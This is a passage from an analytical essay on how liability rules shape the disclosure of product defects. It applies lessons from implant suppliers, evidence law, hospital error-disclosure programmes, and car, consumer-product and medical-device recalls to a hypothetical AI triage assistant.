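DuPont was sued even though it had taken precautions that resemble those of AI developers today. It told customers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they must rely on their own medical judgement. It often also referred them to research on the harmful reactions that finished implants could cause, which was a form of disclosure to business partners.

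In January 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers, as Galasso and Luo document in their appendix. The company stopped selling material for permanent implants. Other large suppliers left the market too, and in an industry survey about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers. Many of those that stayed demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance to honour them.

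Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were concentrated, to isolate the effect on implants that were not the main targets. The two groups of patents followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the number expected from the trend in other devices.

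The study compared American firms with foreign ones to check whether implant innovation fell only because customers had become afraid of implants. The foreign firms sold into the same market but had easier access to foreign materials. Implant patents by American firms fell relative to those by foreign firms, which suggests that the loss of suppliers was an important cause. The suppliers' own innovation in polymers did not fall significantly, because implants were a negligible part of their business. The version published in 2022 reports the same contrast between implants and polymers.

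Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the US Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers* (2023), a supplier of implant materials is generally not liable unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material failed to meet the contract's requirements. *Good News About Biomaterials, But* (1998), in the trade magazine MD+DI, noted that the protection had limits where a court found evidence of negligence. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years after the Act, but the study does not establish that the Act caused the recovery.

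These numbers cover patents, and nobody measured what suppliers told their customers. The case still matters for disclosure because a supplier that leaves a market has no customers there to warn. The exemption also leaves a supplier whose material meets the specification with little liability to avoid, so it has little financial reason to warn about a danger that the specification does not mention.

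More liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which higher liability was associated with more research or more patents on average, partly because companies developed safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), by the same researchers, found that lawsuits against medical device companies reduced new product launches in the affected category, but the decline did not spread to other categories and patenting did not slow. The implant case was unusual because the lawsuits threatened suppliers that a whole industry depended on.

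### Joint liability that contracts cannot shift

A legislature could make the developer and the deployer jointly liable for a patient's injury and forbid contracts that shift the loss from one to the other. EU law already makes manufacturers jointly liable to the patient, but it does not clearly ban such contracts between them.

The main argument for joint liability is that it would give a developer a stronger financial reason to disclose the defects it knows about. If the developer in the first example bore 50% of the loss instead of 3%, it would disclose a flaw even if doing so cost it up to $9 million, compared with $540,000 before. Each company would also pay for the other's mistakes, so the clinic group would have a reason to pass on complaints and the developer would have a reason to ask for them. The developer also could not rely on an indemnity to shift the loss back to a small company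 that had no money to pay it.

An equal split of liability would still not lead a company to disclose a flaw if disclosure cost $10 million. The law could instead increase the share of liability for any company that concealed a flaw, which would work in the same way as lifting a liability cap.

Developers could still raise their fees if indemnities were banned, and if Tsoy's result holds, customers would pay for the developers' new liability that way. That weakens the claim that joint liability would relieve small firms of the cost, but developers would still have a motive to disclose defects once the fees are set.

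Opponents of joint liability can point to DuPont, which patients sued largely because it had money. Galasso and Luo explain that a claimant with a small chance of winning will sue only a defendant that can pay a large award. Joint liability would make large AI developers similarly attractive targets, even when the fault lay in a clinic's booking page. Legal costs alone could be high. DuPont spent $40 million on them without losing a trial.

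The developer might then leave the market. In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier first raises its price as its expected liability grows, and then withdraws. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and the most each buyer would pay for it is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The supplier charges $50, and half of them buy. If each sale brings an expected liability of $40, it charges $70 and only 30% buy. If the expected liability exceeds $100, the supplier would lose money at any price buyers would pay. An AI developer in that position could ban medical uses, and triage firms might turn to open-weight models, whose makers may be unable to warn them about defects.

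The risk that suppliers will leave the market is probably smaller for AI than it was for implants. Suppliers earned only a tiny fraction as much from implant polymers as from their other business, while some AI developers sell products designed for healthcare and would lose more by leaving. But Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many of the firms that build on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt.

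Joint liability could also make companies less open with each other. If a court divides the final cost according to fault, anything the fine-tuner admits about its appointment records helps the developer's case against it. Both companies may tell their engineers to write down as little as possible.

*Procurement in Supply Chains when the End-Product Exhibits the "Weakest Link" Property* (Baiman, Netessine and Kunreuther, 2004) examines a "group warranty", under which all suppliers pay for a failed product, whoever caused the failure. The paper suggests this for cases where tracing the fault is impossible or too expensive, and mentions the dispute between Ford and the tyre maker Firestone over why Ford Explorers rolled over. If each company's share is fixed, the companies can discuss the cause without changing who pays. But each company then bears only part of the harm its carelessness causes,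 so it has less reason to be careful.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) favours dividing liability between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm, such as data that has become outdated or that someone has deliberately manipulated. It argues that liability would oblige companies to know what went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach of the law. This approach would improve record-keeping, but it would also bring back the argument over who was at fault.

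As a possible compromise, a contract could require the companies to investigate early failures and split liability for later ones in fixed shares. Soon after a model's release, the companies still have the logs and the original versions, so they have a fair chance of finding the cause. Two years later, the developer may have retired the base model, so a fixed split might be more sensible.

A law could also make protection depend on disclosure. Under the 1998 Act, a supplier's protection depends on whether its material met the contract's requirements. A similar law for AI could limit a developer's liability only if the developer had promptly told its customers about the dangerous flaws it knew of. Developers would then have less reason to leave the medical market and more reason to warn their customers. The law would also have to prevent developers from qualifying for protection by never looking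 for flaws.

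## Can a company's own defect report be used against it?

In an American lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can usually demand a company's own report about a defect and show it to the jury. The main exception covers fixes the company made to the product after the injury, but mostly not what it wrote about the cause. EU courts can also order a company to hand over evidence, and they must take any recall into account.

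### What a report adds to a lawsuit

Suppose the fine-tuner's engineers write in a March memo that the triage assistant misjudges asthma attacks. The patient collapses in June and sues. The firm has to produce the memo in discovery, the stage of an American case in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The rule against hearsay keeps out many statements made outside court, but it doesn't exclude a company's own statements when they are offered against it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) cites an appeal decision that allowed a manufacturer's recall letter and an employee's memos about the recall as evidence on this ground.

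The memo would help prove what the firm knew, which matters most for failure to warn and for punitive damages. If the firm had instead sent the memo to the clinic group in March and advised it to switch the assistant off, the memo would show that the firm had acted responsibly. The clinic group would then also have known about the defect, and if it left the assistant running, the warning would be evidence against the group.

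A company also takes a legal risk if it stays silent about a defect. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case decided on appeal in 1981, the jury heard that Ford's crash tests had shown the weakness of the Pinto's fuel tank. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy badly burned in a rear-end collision, and the trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million. A company that destroys such records may be in a worse position, since a court can tell the jury to assume that the missing documents were unfavourable. In many states, fraudulent concealment also extends the deadline for suing.

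A company is in the worst legal position when it has a written record of a danger and has done nothing about it. It can avoid this by acting on the dangers it finds, but also by not recording them.

### What Rule 407 keeps out

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants from using "subsequent remedial measures" to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. These are steps taken after an injury that would have made it less likely if taken earlier. The main reason for the rule, according to the drafters' notes in the US Code's *Rule 407* (2010), is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. The notes add that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because even a careful company learns from accidents.

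The rule has exceptions. A claimant may use a repair to contradict a witness. If the company disputes that it controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible, the claimant may also use the repair to prove the disputed point. AI companies are likely to dispute control. If the developer argues that only the fine-tuner could have corrected the assistant, the patient could show that the developer corrected it in July. The developer could keep that evidence out by conceding control, but would then lose part of its defence.

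Federal courts have applied the rule to recalls. In *Chase v. General Motors Corporation* (Widener, 1988), a woman suffered brain damage when her Chevrolet Citation hit another car on an icy road in January 1982. General Motors recalled the model in February 1983 to change its brake linings. Her lawyers told the jury that no sensible business would spend millions on a recall if the brakes were sound, and she won more than $2.2 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because the jury should not have heard about the recall.

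General Motors had made the same change on its assembly line in July 1980, after selling her the car but before the crash. The court held that Rule 407 did not protect that change. The timing matters for software that companies update every few weeks. If the fine-tuner corrects the assistant in May but one clinic keeps the old version, a patient hurt there in June may use the correction as evidence, while a patient hurt in April may not.

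A company's investigation of an accident gets less legal protection than the repairs it makes afterwards. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* (Africk, 2017), an injured worker's employer wrote a report within two days of the accident. The defendant wanted to use the report to shift blame to the employer. The judge allowed the findings about the cause but removed a list of seven corrective actions. Massachusetts also excludes the results of a defendant's investigation.

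The employer in *Ponds* could object only because it had joined the lawsuit. Federal courts agree that Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of repairs made by a company outside the case. If the patient sues only the clinic group, the group can therefore use the fine-tuner's later retraining as evidence that the fine-tuner was at fault. A fine-tuner that corrects the assistant promptly may thus give its customer evidence against it.

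Courts disagree about whether a repair must be linked to the injury for evidence of the repair to be excluded. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, contrasts two cases. In 2007 an appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a medical cooling device and called the maker's motive for the change irrelevant. In 2021 a trial judge in a case about hernia mesh required a causal link between the injury and the later measure. McQuillan prefers the second approach because otherwise evidence of almost any later improvement could be excluded. Under that approach, a developer that released a new model for commercial reasons might not be able to exclude evidence that the new model handles asthma better.

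State courts have their own rules. Texas Rule of Evidence 407 makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible "to prove the defect". If the court treated the fine-tuner as a manufacturer, its email to the clinic group would closely fit that wording. The kind of disclosure that gets a defect fixed fastest is therefore also good evidence for the claimant in Texas.

Even an admissible recall notice may prove little. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a federal court in Mississippi held in 2011 that recall notices did not by themselves show that the product at issue was defective. That argument works well when only some batches are faulty, but it is weaker for a hosted model because every customer on the same version uses the same model.

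### Does the rule restore the motive to recall?

A recall brings more claims from past victims because they learn what may have hurt them and because their cases become easier to prove. Rule 407 addresses only the second effect, so it removes only part of the motive for silence in Ben-Shahar's model.

Even if the rule halved the increase in successful claims, the company with $90 million of past harm in the earlier example would still recall too rarely. The remaining increase can be large because a recall like Baycol's can prompt thousands of lawsuits even if no jury sees the recall notice.

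The benefit may be smaller in practice. Faegre Drinker, a law firm that defends manufacturers, complains in *Defective Logic* (2025) that Rule 407 does little to stop claimants from citing recalls in court and in settlement talks. Some cite recalls of batches that did not include their unit. Because the rule limits what jurors may hear, it has less force in cases that never reach a jury.

In 1974 the California Supreme Court doubted that mass producers needed the rule. It refused to apply the state's version to strict liability, reasoning that a manufacturer would hardly leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep an improvement from being used as evidence against it. Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a teaching text, points out that neither side has data on whether the rule changes what mass producers do. The claim that Rule 407 encourages recalls therefore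 rests on theory, which supports only a partial effect.

### Recalls and evidence in the EU

The EU's product liability Directive has no equivalent of Rule 407. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) lists recalls, whether started by a regulator or the company, among the circumstances that courts must consider when deciding whether a product is defective. The preamble adds that a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect, so the company can still argue that it acted out of caution.

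A court cannot find a product defective solely because the manufacturer later supplied a better version or an update. A developer that silently corrects its model may therefore be slightly safer legally than one that announces a recall, though a court could count a safety patch as a "relevant intervention" too.

The Directive also makes it harder for companies to keep defects secret. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the transcript and the hospital's records, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a large set of test logs.

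If the fine-tuner refuses to disclose its asthma tests, the court presumes that the assistant is defective. The fine-tuner may rebut the presumption, but that would be difficult without producing the evidence it withheld. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

A company that never tested has little to hand over, but this protects it less than it might expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut this presumption too.

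These rules reduce what a company gains by hiding a report from someone who is already suing. They do not help a patient who blames his asthma and never suspects the assistant. They also apply only to the parties to the case, so a patient who wants the developer's test results under the Directive has to sue the developer.

### What lawyers tell investigators to leave out

American companies can use legal privilege to withhold some documents from claimants. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule covers material prepared for expected litigation. After a cyberattack, companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the technical investigators.

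In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how legal privilege affects what investigators write. They conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022. Participants did not want to be recorded, so one researcher took notes, and the team later asked all participants to check a summary of the findings.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to document "all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled arguing for days over whether to call a server vulnerable.

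Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the client makes only three, a later victim can cite the other six as evidence of negligence. Investigators therefore often gave their advice orally, although one pointed out that this doesn't work for a list of 7,000 internet addresses. Companies were also more likely to commission a report when their security had been good, so the worst failures tended to be the least documented.

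Business partners received little more. Lawyers commonly gave them brief oral updates limited to facts, because sharing a document could destroy its privilege. In the triage example, the clinic group might learn by phone that the fine-tuner was looking into some answers about breathing problems, but have nothing in writing to pass on to its doctors.

Court decisions had made lawyers more cautious. Several blamed a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and one said the share of their cases with a written report had fallen from about three-quarters to less than a quarter. In January 2021 another federal court ordered a hacked law firm to give its forensic report to a former client, according to WSGR's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021).

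Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are across the industry, and the researchers did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. They also found a much weaker effect on security tests done before an attack. Courts rarely treat such tests as privileged, but most interviewees thought companies would run them anyway because preventing attacks mattered more than keeping the results secret. Some lawyers still toned down alarming findings.

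This distinction matters for AI, where companies find many flaws in routine testing. The fine-tuner might keep testing its assistant but stop writing candid reports once a patient has been hurt. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect AI companies to hide forensic findings, as companies have done after cyberattacks. They base this on cyber insurance because there is no comparable evidence from AI yet.

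### Reports that carry some protection

Some American safety laws are meant to reduce the legal risk of reporting. A medical device maker can report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration without admitting that its device was the cause. A company that reports a possible defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission may also deny that the defect exists.

Under these non-admission clauses, a report does not count as an admission, but a claimant may still offer it as evidence of what the company knew. Device law gives hospitals stronger protection. Private claimants may not use a hospital's mandatory reports at all unless the hospital knew they contained false information. If the triage assistant were a regulated device, a hospital that deployed it could report defects with less legal risk than the firm that made it. It is hard to tell how either protection affects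 the number of reports, because the law requires many of them anyway.

Aviation has a voluntary reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and crashed near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million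 reports.

That number shows that people will report under these conditions, but not how many accidents the reports prevented. The protection also differs from what an AI company would want, because it shields individuals from a regulator's penalties but does not stop passengers from suing an airline.

Trout and colleagues propose a similar anonymous database for AI, run by the American standards agency NIST, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because there are only a few large developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a detailed account of a flaw may reveal whose model it concerns. If the database removed those details, the triage firm could not tell whether the warning applied to its own assistant.

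### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors. It investigated complaints, explained what had happened, and offered compensation when its care was at fault. It defended itself when it believed the care was reasonable.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the periods before and after full implementation of the programme. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Average monthly liability costs fell by 59%. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later years, so the programme may not have caused all of the decline.

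A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes did use comparison hospitals. It found improvements at some of them and no worsening of liability at any. This is better evidence that hospitals can disclose errors without paying more, but weaker evidence that disclosure saves them money.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) provides contrary evidence from state apology laws. These laws prevent a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. The study used eight years of claims data from an insurer that covered 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

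The two results are compatible because an apology law changes only what a jury may hear. It does not require anyone to investigate or pay, so a patient may learn of an error, receive no offer and go to a lawyer. In Michigan, the hospital that disclosed the error could also offer money straight away. The surgical difference fits this explanation too, since a patient usually notices when an operation goes wrong but may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology. The missed asthma emergency is more like the missed diagnosis.

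An AI company that copied only the apology laws might therefore face more claims. Copying Michigan would be harder, because the health system there employed and insured its own doctors, so one organisation could decide to pay. In the triage case, the fine-tuner, the clinic group and their insurers would first have to agree on who was at fault.

### Safe harbours for AI companies

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Some proposals protect outside researchers who look for flaws, but others would protect the companies. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many civil claims over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their models to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish and update information about the model's design and known failures. The protection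 would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The Act might help the developer if a nurse used the triage assistant to advise callers, but probably not if patients used it on their own.

The main objection to immunity is that it gives a company less reason to prevent harm. Suppose retraining a model would cost $5 million and prevent $30 million of harm. A developer liable for 80% of that harm would save $24 million in liability by retraining, so it would retrain. If publishing a description of the flaw makes the developer immune, retraining saves it nothing in liability. The doctor then bears the risk of a flaw that only the developer can correct. Trout and colleagues want governments to make reporting easier, but they oppose blanket immunity for companies that obtain a safety certificate.

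A narrower safe harbour would protect the report but leave the company liable for the injury. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for investigations after a cyberattack, which a company would keep even if it shared the findings with regulators, insurers or business partners. In return, companies would have to disclose specified technical evidence that victims could use in court. Under a similar rule for AI, the fine-tuner could send the clinic group a frank analysis of the missed emergencies, and the patient would still get the logs and test results. The company would still have a reason to prevent harm, but it would also still face new claims from victims who learned of the flaw.

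Reducing those claims reduces what victims receive. Under Ben-Shahar's proposal, a company that recalls a product would owe its past victims, in total, only as much as it would have paid had it stayed silent. If the company would have stayed silent, the proposal does not weaken its motive to prevent harm, and it spreads the same money among more of the people the company hurt. If a newspaper was about to expose the flaw anyway, the company would owe less for telling people what they would soon have learned. A court would have to decide which situation applied, probably from the company's internal messages.

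## What do recalls of cars, consumer products and medical devices show?

American companies that sell consumer products, cars or medical devices must tell a regulator about certain dangers, even when silence would cost them less in lawsuits. The records show that many reports came late and that some warnings stalled between a supplier and its customers, or inside a single company. They do not show how much of the delay was due to liability, because these companies faced lawsuits, reporting duties and penalties at the same time.

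| | Consumer products | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers, importers, distributors, retailers | Carmakers and parts makers | Makers, importers, hospitals |
| What starts the clock | Information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect | A decision that a defect affects safety | News that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury; for makers, also some malfunctions |
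| Usual deadline | 24 hours | 5 working days | 30 days; 10 working days for hospitals |
| Most a regulator can fine for related violations | $17.15 million | $139.4 million | $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments |

### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods such as heaters and toys. Its reporting rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), apply to every company that makes, imports, distributes or retails a product. Each must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. Complaints, test results, lawsuits and letters from other firms count as such information, and a company should not wait for an injury before reporting.

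A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, CPSC assumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Ignoring complaints is therefore no defence, but the rules do not require a company to test a product that nobody has complained about.

The regulation's examples of defects include a garage fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level but doesn't. The fan is defective because people rely on it, even if no one knows why it fails. If a similar rule covered the triage assistant, the fine-tuner could not delay reporting until it learned whether the base model or its own training data had caused the missed emergencies.

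A retailer or distributor can meet its reporting duty by writing to the manufacturer and sending CPSC a copy. A company may stay silent if it actually knows that someone else has adequately informed CPSC, but it may not assume so. This rule partly solves the problem of two companies each waiting for the other to disclose a flaw. The public may still hear nothing for some time, because CPSC does not routinely release a report until its staff have made a preliminary judgement about the hazard.

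Manufacturers must also report certain lawsuits to the regulator, so liability itself triggers disclosure. Broadly, the duty applies when three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in a settlement or a win for the claimant within a two-year period.

Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, CPSC can fine a company that knowingly fails to report, and each product counts as a separate violation. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the limits at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series. A company reaches the second limit with 143 products, so the maximum fine for hiding a defect is the same for 143 heaters as for two million. In Ben-Shahar's model, a penalty has to increase with past harm to cancel a company's motive for silence, but this one can't increase beyond the limit.

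Senator Peter Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) argues that larger fines would give companies more reason to comply. The bill it describes, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026* (2026), would raise the maximum fine to $250,000 per violation and remove the cap on total fines for a related series of violations.

### Gree's dehumidifiers

Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, sold dehumidifiers in the United States under a dozen brand names, including Frigidaire and Kenmore. According to prosecutors, two executives of its American sales company, Charley Loh and Simon Chu, knew by September 2012 that the machines could overheat and catch fire. The company kept selling them and did not tell CPSC for at least six months. Gree announced a recall in September 2013 that eventually covered about 2.5 million machines. Owners had reported more than 450 fires.

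In 2016 Gree agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million, a record at the time but only about $6 per machine. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a company under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In 2021 the American sales company pleaded guilty to failing to report, and the Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million. A jury convicted Loh and Chu in 2023, and in 2025 a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison.

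Loh and Chu had a duty to report even though their company only sold the machines, which were made in China. A supply contract could have required Gree to pay for the fires, but it could not have transferred their prison sentences to anyone else. Personal criminal liability therefore reaches executives even when their company, such as a reseller, bears little of the loss. One prosecution isn't enough to tell whether other executives now report sooner.

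### Cars and their parts

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs a slower system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The report must describe the risk, estimate what share of the vehicles have the defect, and list in order the events that led to the determination.

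CPSC's reporting period starts when a company receives worrying information, whereas NHTSA's starts when the company concludes that there is a defect. A carmaker can therefore delay reporting by not reaching that conclusion. NHTSA limits this by also penalising manufacturers that should have reached it earlier, but it then has to prove when they should have done so.

The rules divide the duty to report defects between carmakers and their suppliers. If only one carmaker uses a faulty part, a report from either company is enough. If several use it, the supplier must report the part and name every manufacturer that bought it, and each carmaker must report its own vehicles. An AI developer under the same rule would have to give the regulator a list of every firm that buys access to a flawed model, and the regulator could then check which of them had acted. The developer could compile that list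 from its billing records, but not if it had released the weights for anyone to download.

Manufacturers must also send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter, whether or not they suspect a defect. According to NHTSA, large carmakers' data include claims about deaths and injuries, and the numbers of consumer complaints and warranty claims. Under *49 CFR Part 579*, most parts makers report only claims and notices about deaths, and send nothing if they have received none. The data are due 60 days after the quarter ends, so a claim that arrives in early January may not reach NHTSA until the end of May.

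These rules require the least reporting from parts suppliers, even though suppliers may see the most evidence of defects. A supplier that sells the same part to ten carmakers could notice a pattern across all ten, much as an AI developer could notice one across 300 triage services, but the supplier does not have to report injuries or complaints. The definition of a field report (an internal account of how a vehicle performed) also excludes legally privileged documents, so a carmaker that runs its investigation through lawyers may have less to hand over.

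The fines are larger than CPSC's. In July 2026, *Civil and Criminal Penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, listed maximum fines of $27,874 per violation and about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. Each vehicle can count as a violation, so a carmaker can reach the higher limit with about 5,000 vehicles. People who file a false report or fail to report can avoid criminal penalties by correcting the false report or omission within 30 days, provided they did not know that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident.

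### Takata's false test data

Takata, a Japanese company, made airbag inflators for most of the world's large carmakers. An inflator burns a propellant to fill the airbag. In the late 1990s Takata began developing inflators that used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity. The propellant then burns too fast, and the metal case can burst and throw fragments at the driver.

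Takata admitted in a plea agreement that from about 2000 it had given carmakers false test reports. In its own tests, some inflators had missed the carmakers' specifications and some had ruptured. The carmakers chose the inflators partly because of the false reports.

In 2004 a Takata airbag inflator burst in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly, and Honda did not issue a recall. After more ruptures, Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008. Takata blamed production errors in particular batches, which kept the early recalls small. In May 2009 an inflator fragment killed an 18-year-old driver in Oklahoma, and Honda recalled several hundred thousand more cars. Several other carmakers began large recalls only in 2013.

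In May 2015, under pressure from NHTSA, Takata declared about 34 million inflators in American cars defective, more than six years after Honda's first recall. Throughout that time, a rule required suppliers to report a defective part sold to several carmakers and name the buyers. But the rule applies only once the supplier decides that the part is defective, and Takata had blamed the problem on limited batches.

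Honda's own reporting was also incomplete. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million because its early-warning reports over 11 years had left out 1,729 claims about deaths and injuries, along with some warranty data. Not all of these claims concerned airbags. Honda blamed data-entry mistakes and too narrow a reading of the rules. NHTSA had therefore been looking for patterns in data that lacked many of the most serious cases.

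The American recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators, which killed more than two dozen people in the United States. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion: $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to injured people and a $25 million fine. The carmakers' share was about $13 per recalled inflator, far too little to replace one. Takata filed for bankruptcy that June, so the carmakers bore most of the remaining cost of the recalls. Several also paid hundreds of millions of dollars each to settle claims from car owners.

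The carmakers had a strong reason to want the truth, since they would pay for the recalls if Takata could not. But bearing a large share of the liability did not help them learn it while Takata was falsifying the evidence. Honda had its own warnings from 2004, which the other carmakers lacked. If the carmakers had shared information earlier, they might have seen the pattern despite the false reports.

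### General Motors and the ignition switch

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. Tests by the supplier, Delphi, had shown that it did not meet GM's specification. A knee or a heavy key ring could turn off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags.

GM received reports of cars stalling from 2004 but classed the problem as one of customer convenience. In December 2005 it advised dealers to tell affected customers to take heavy items off their key rings. This advice disclosed the problem to business partners, but it described a nuisance and did not mention airbags.

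In April 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch and kept the old part number. Cars built with the new part were safer, but owners of the older cars did not learn of the change. Because the part number was the same, GM's investigators could not work out why the airbag failures seemed to stop with later models. A developer that corrects a hosted model without changing its version name could confuse investigators in the same way.

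People outside GM made the connection first. In a 2007 report, a Wisconsin state trooper linked a fatal crash to the switch. The same year, an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had not deployed in these cars, but the agency decided against it. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a crash in Georgia, took apart old and new switches and found the difference. GM began a recall in February 2014 that grew to about 2.6 million cars.

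Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that engineers, lawyers and committees each knew part of the problem but no one took responsibility for it. A 2008 GM training presentation also told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in writing. Prosecutors took a harsher view of the final delay, finding that some employees knew by the spring of 2012 that the ignition switch could disable airbags, and that GM did not tell NHTSA for about 20 months.

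This case suggests that shared liability is not the only thing that stops companies from disclosing defects. GM designed the car, approved the switch and bore nearly all of the cost, but still took more than a decade to recall the cars. A company's share of liability affects its decision only if the people who decide know about the defect. Dividing a product among companies makes it harder for them to find out, but information can also fail to reach them within a single large company.

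The aftermath of the recall fits Ben-Shahar's model better. GM initially linked 13 deaths to the switch. It then set up a compensation fund, which received more than 4,300 claims, accepted those for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid about $595 million. If only those 13 deaths would have been traced to the switch without a recall, the traced fraction for deaths was about 10%. This estimate is rough because the fund accepted weaker evidence than a court would have. But more than 90% of claims failed, so the model's assumption that every past victim wins is far too strong.

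NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, which came to about $13 per car. Today's maximum would come to about $54 per car, still much less than the $250 that Cho and colleagues estimated for each car in Toyota's recall. The criminal case, which GM paid $900 million to settle, was a greater threat.

GM also lost some legal protection because it had not disclosed the defect. The company had gone through bankruptcy in 2009, and the court's order protected the new GM from many claims against the old one. In 2016 an appeals court refused to apply that protection to claims over the switch, because the company knew or should have known about the defect and had not given the owners proper notice. The effect was similar to that of a contract that removes a company's liability cap if it conceals a defect. GM's managers could hardly have foreseen this outcome, so it probably had little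 influence on their decisions.

### Late reports about medical devices

Medical device makers report injuries and malfunctions individually, whether or not they think a device is defective. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives them 30 calendar days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires importers to send the maker a copy of their reports about deaths and serious injuries.

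Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, according to the FDA. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the maker within ten working days, and a serious injury to the maker. Neither the hospital nor the maker has to establish fault before reporting. Under a similar rule for the triage assistant, the clinic group would have to tell the fine-tuner about the asthma patient's collapse, even if no one had yet decided that the assistant was to blame.

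Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how well manufacturers met their reporting deadline by comparing the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The sample was 4.4 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

Makers filed 71% of the reports on time. They filed 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release, puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but that total seems to include the reports without usable dates. The dates show that about 600,000 reports were late.

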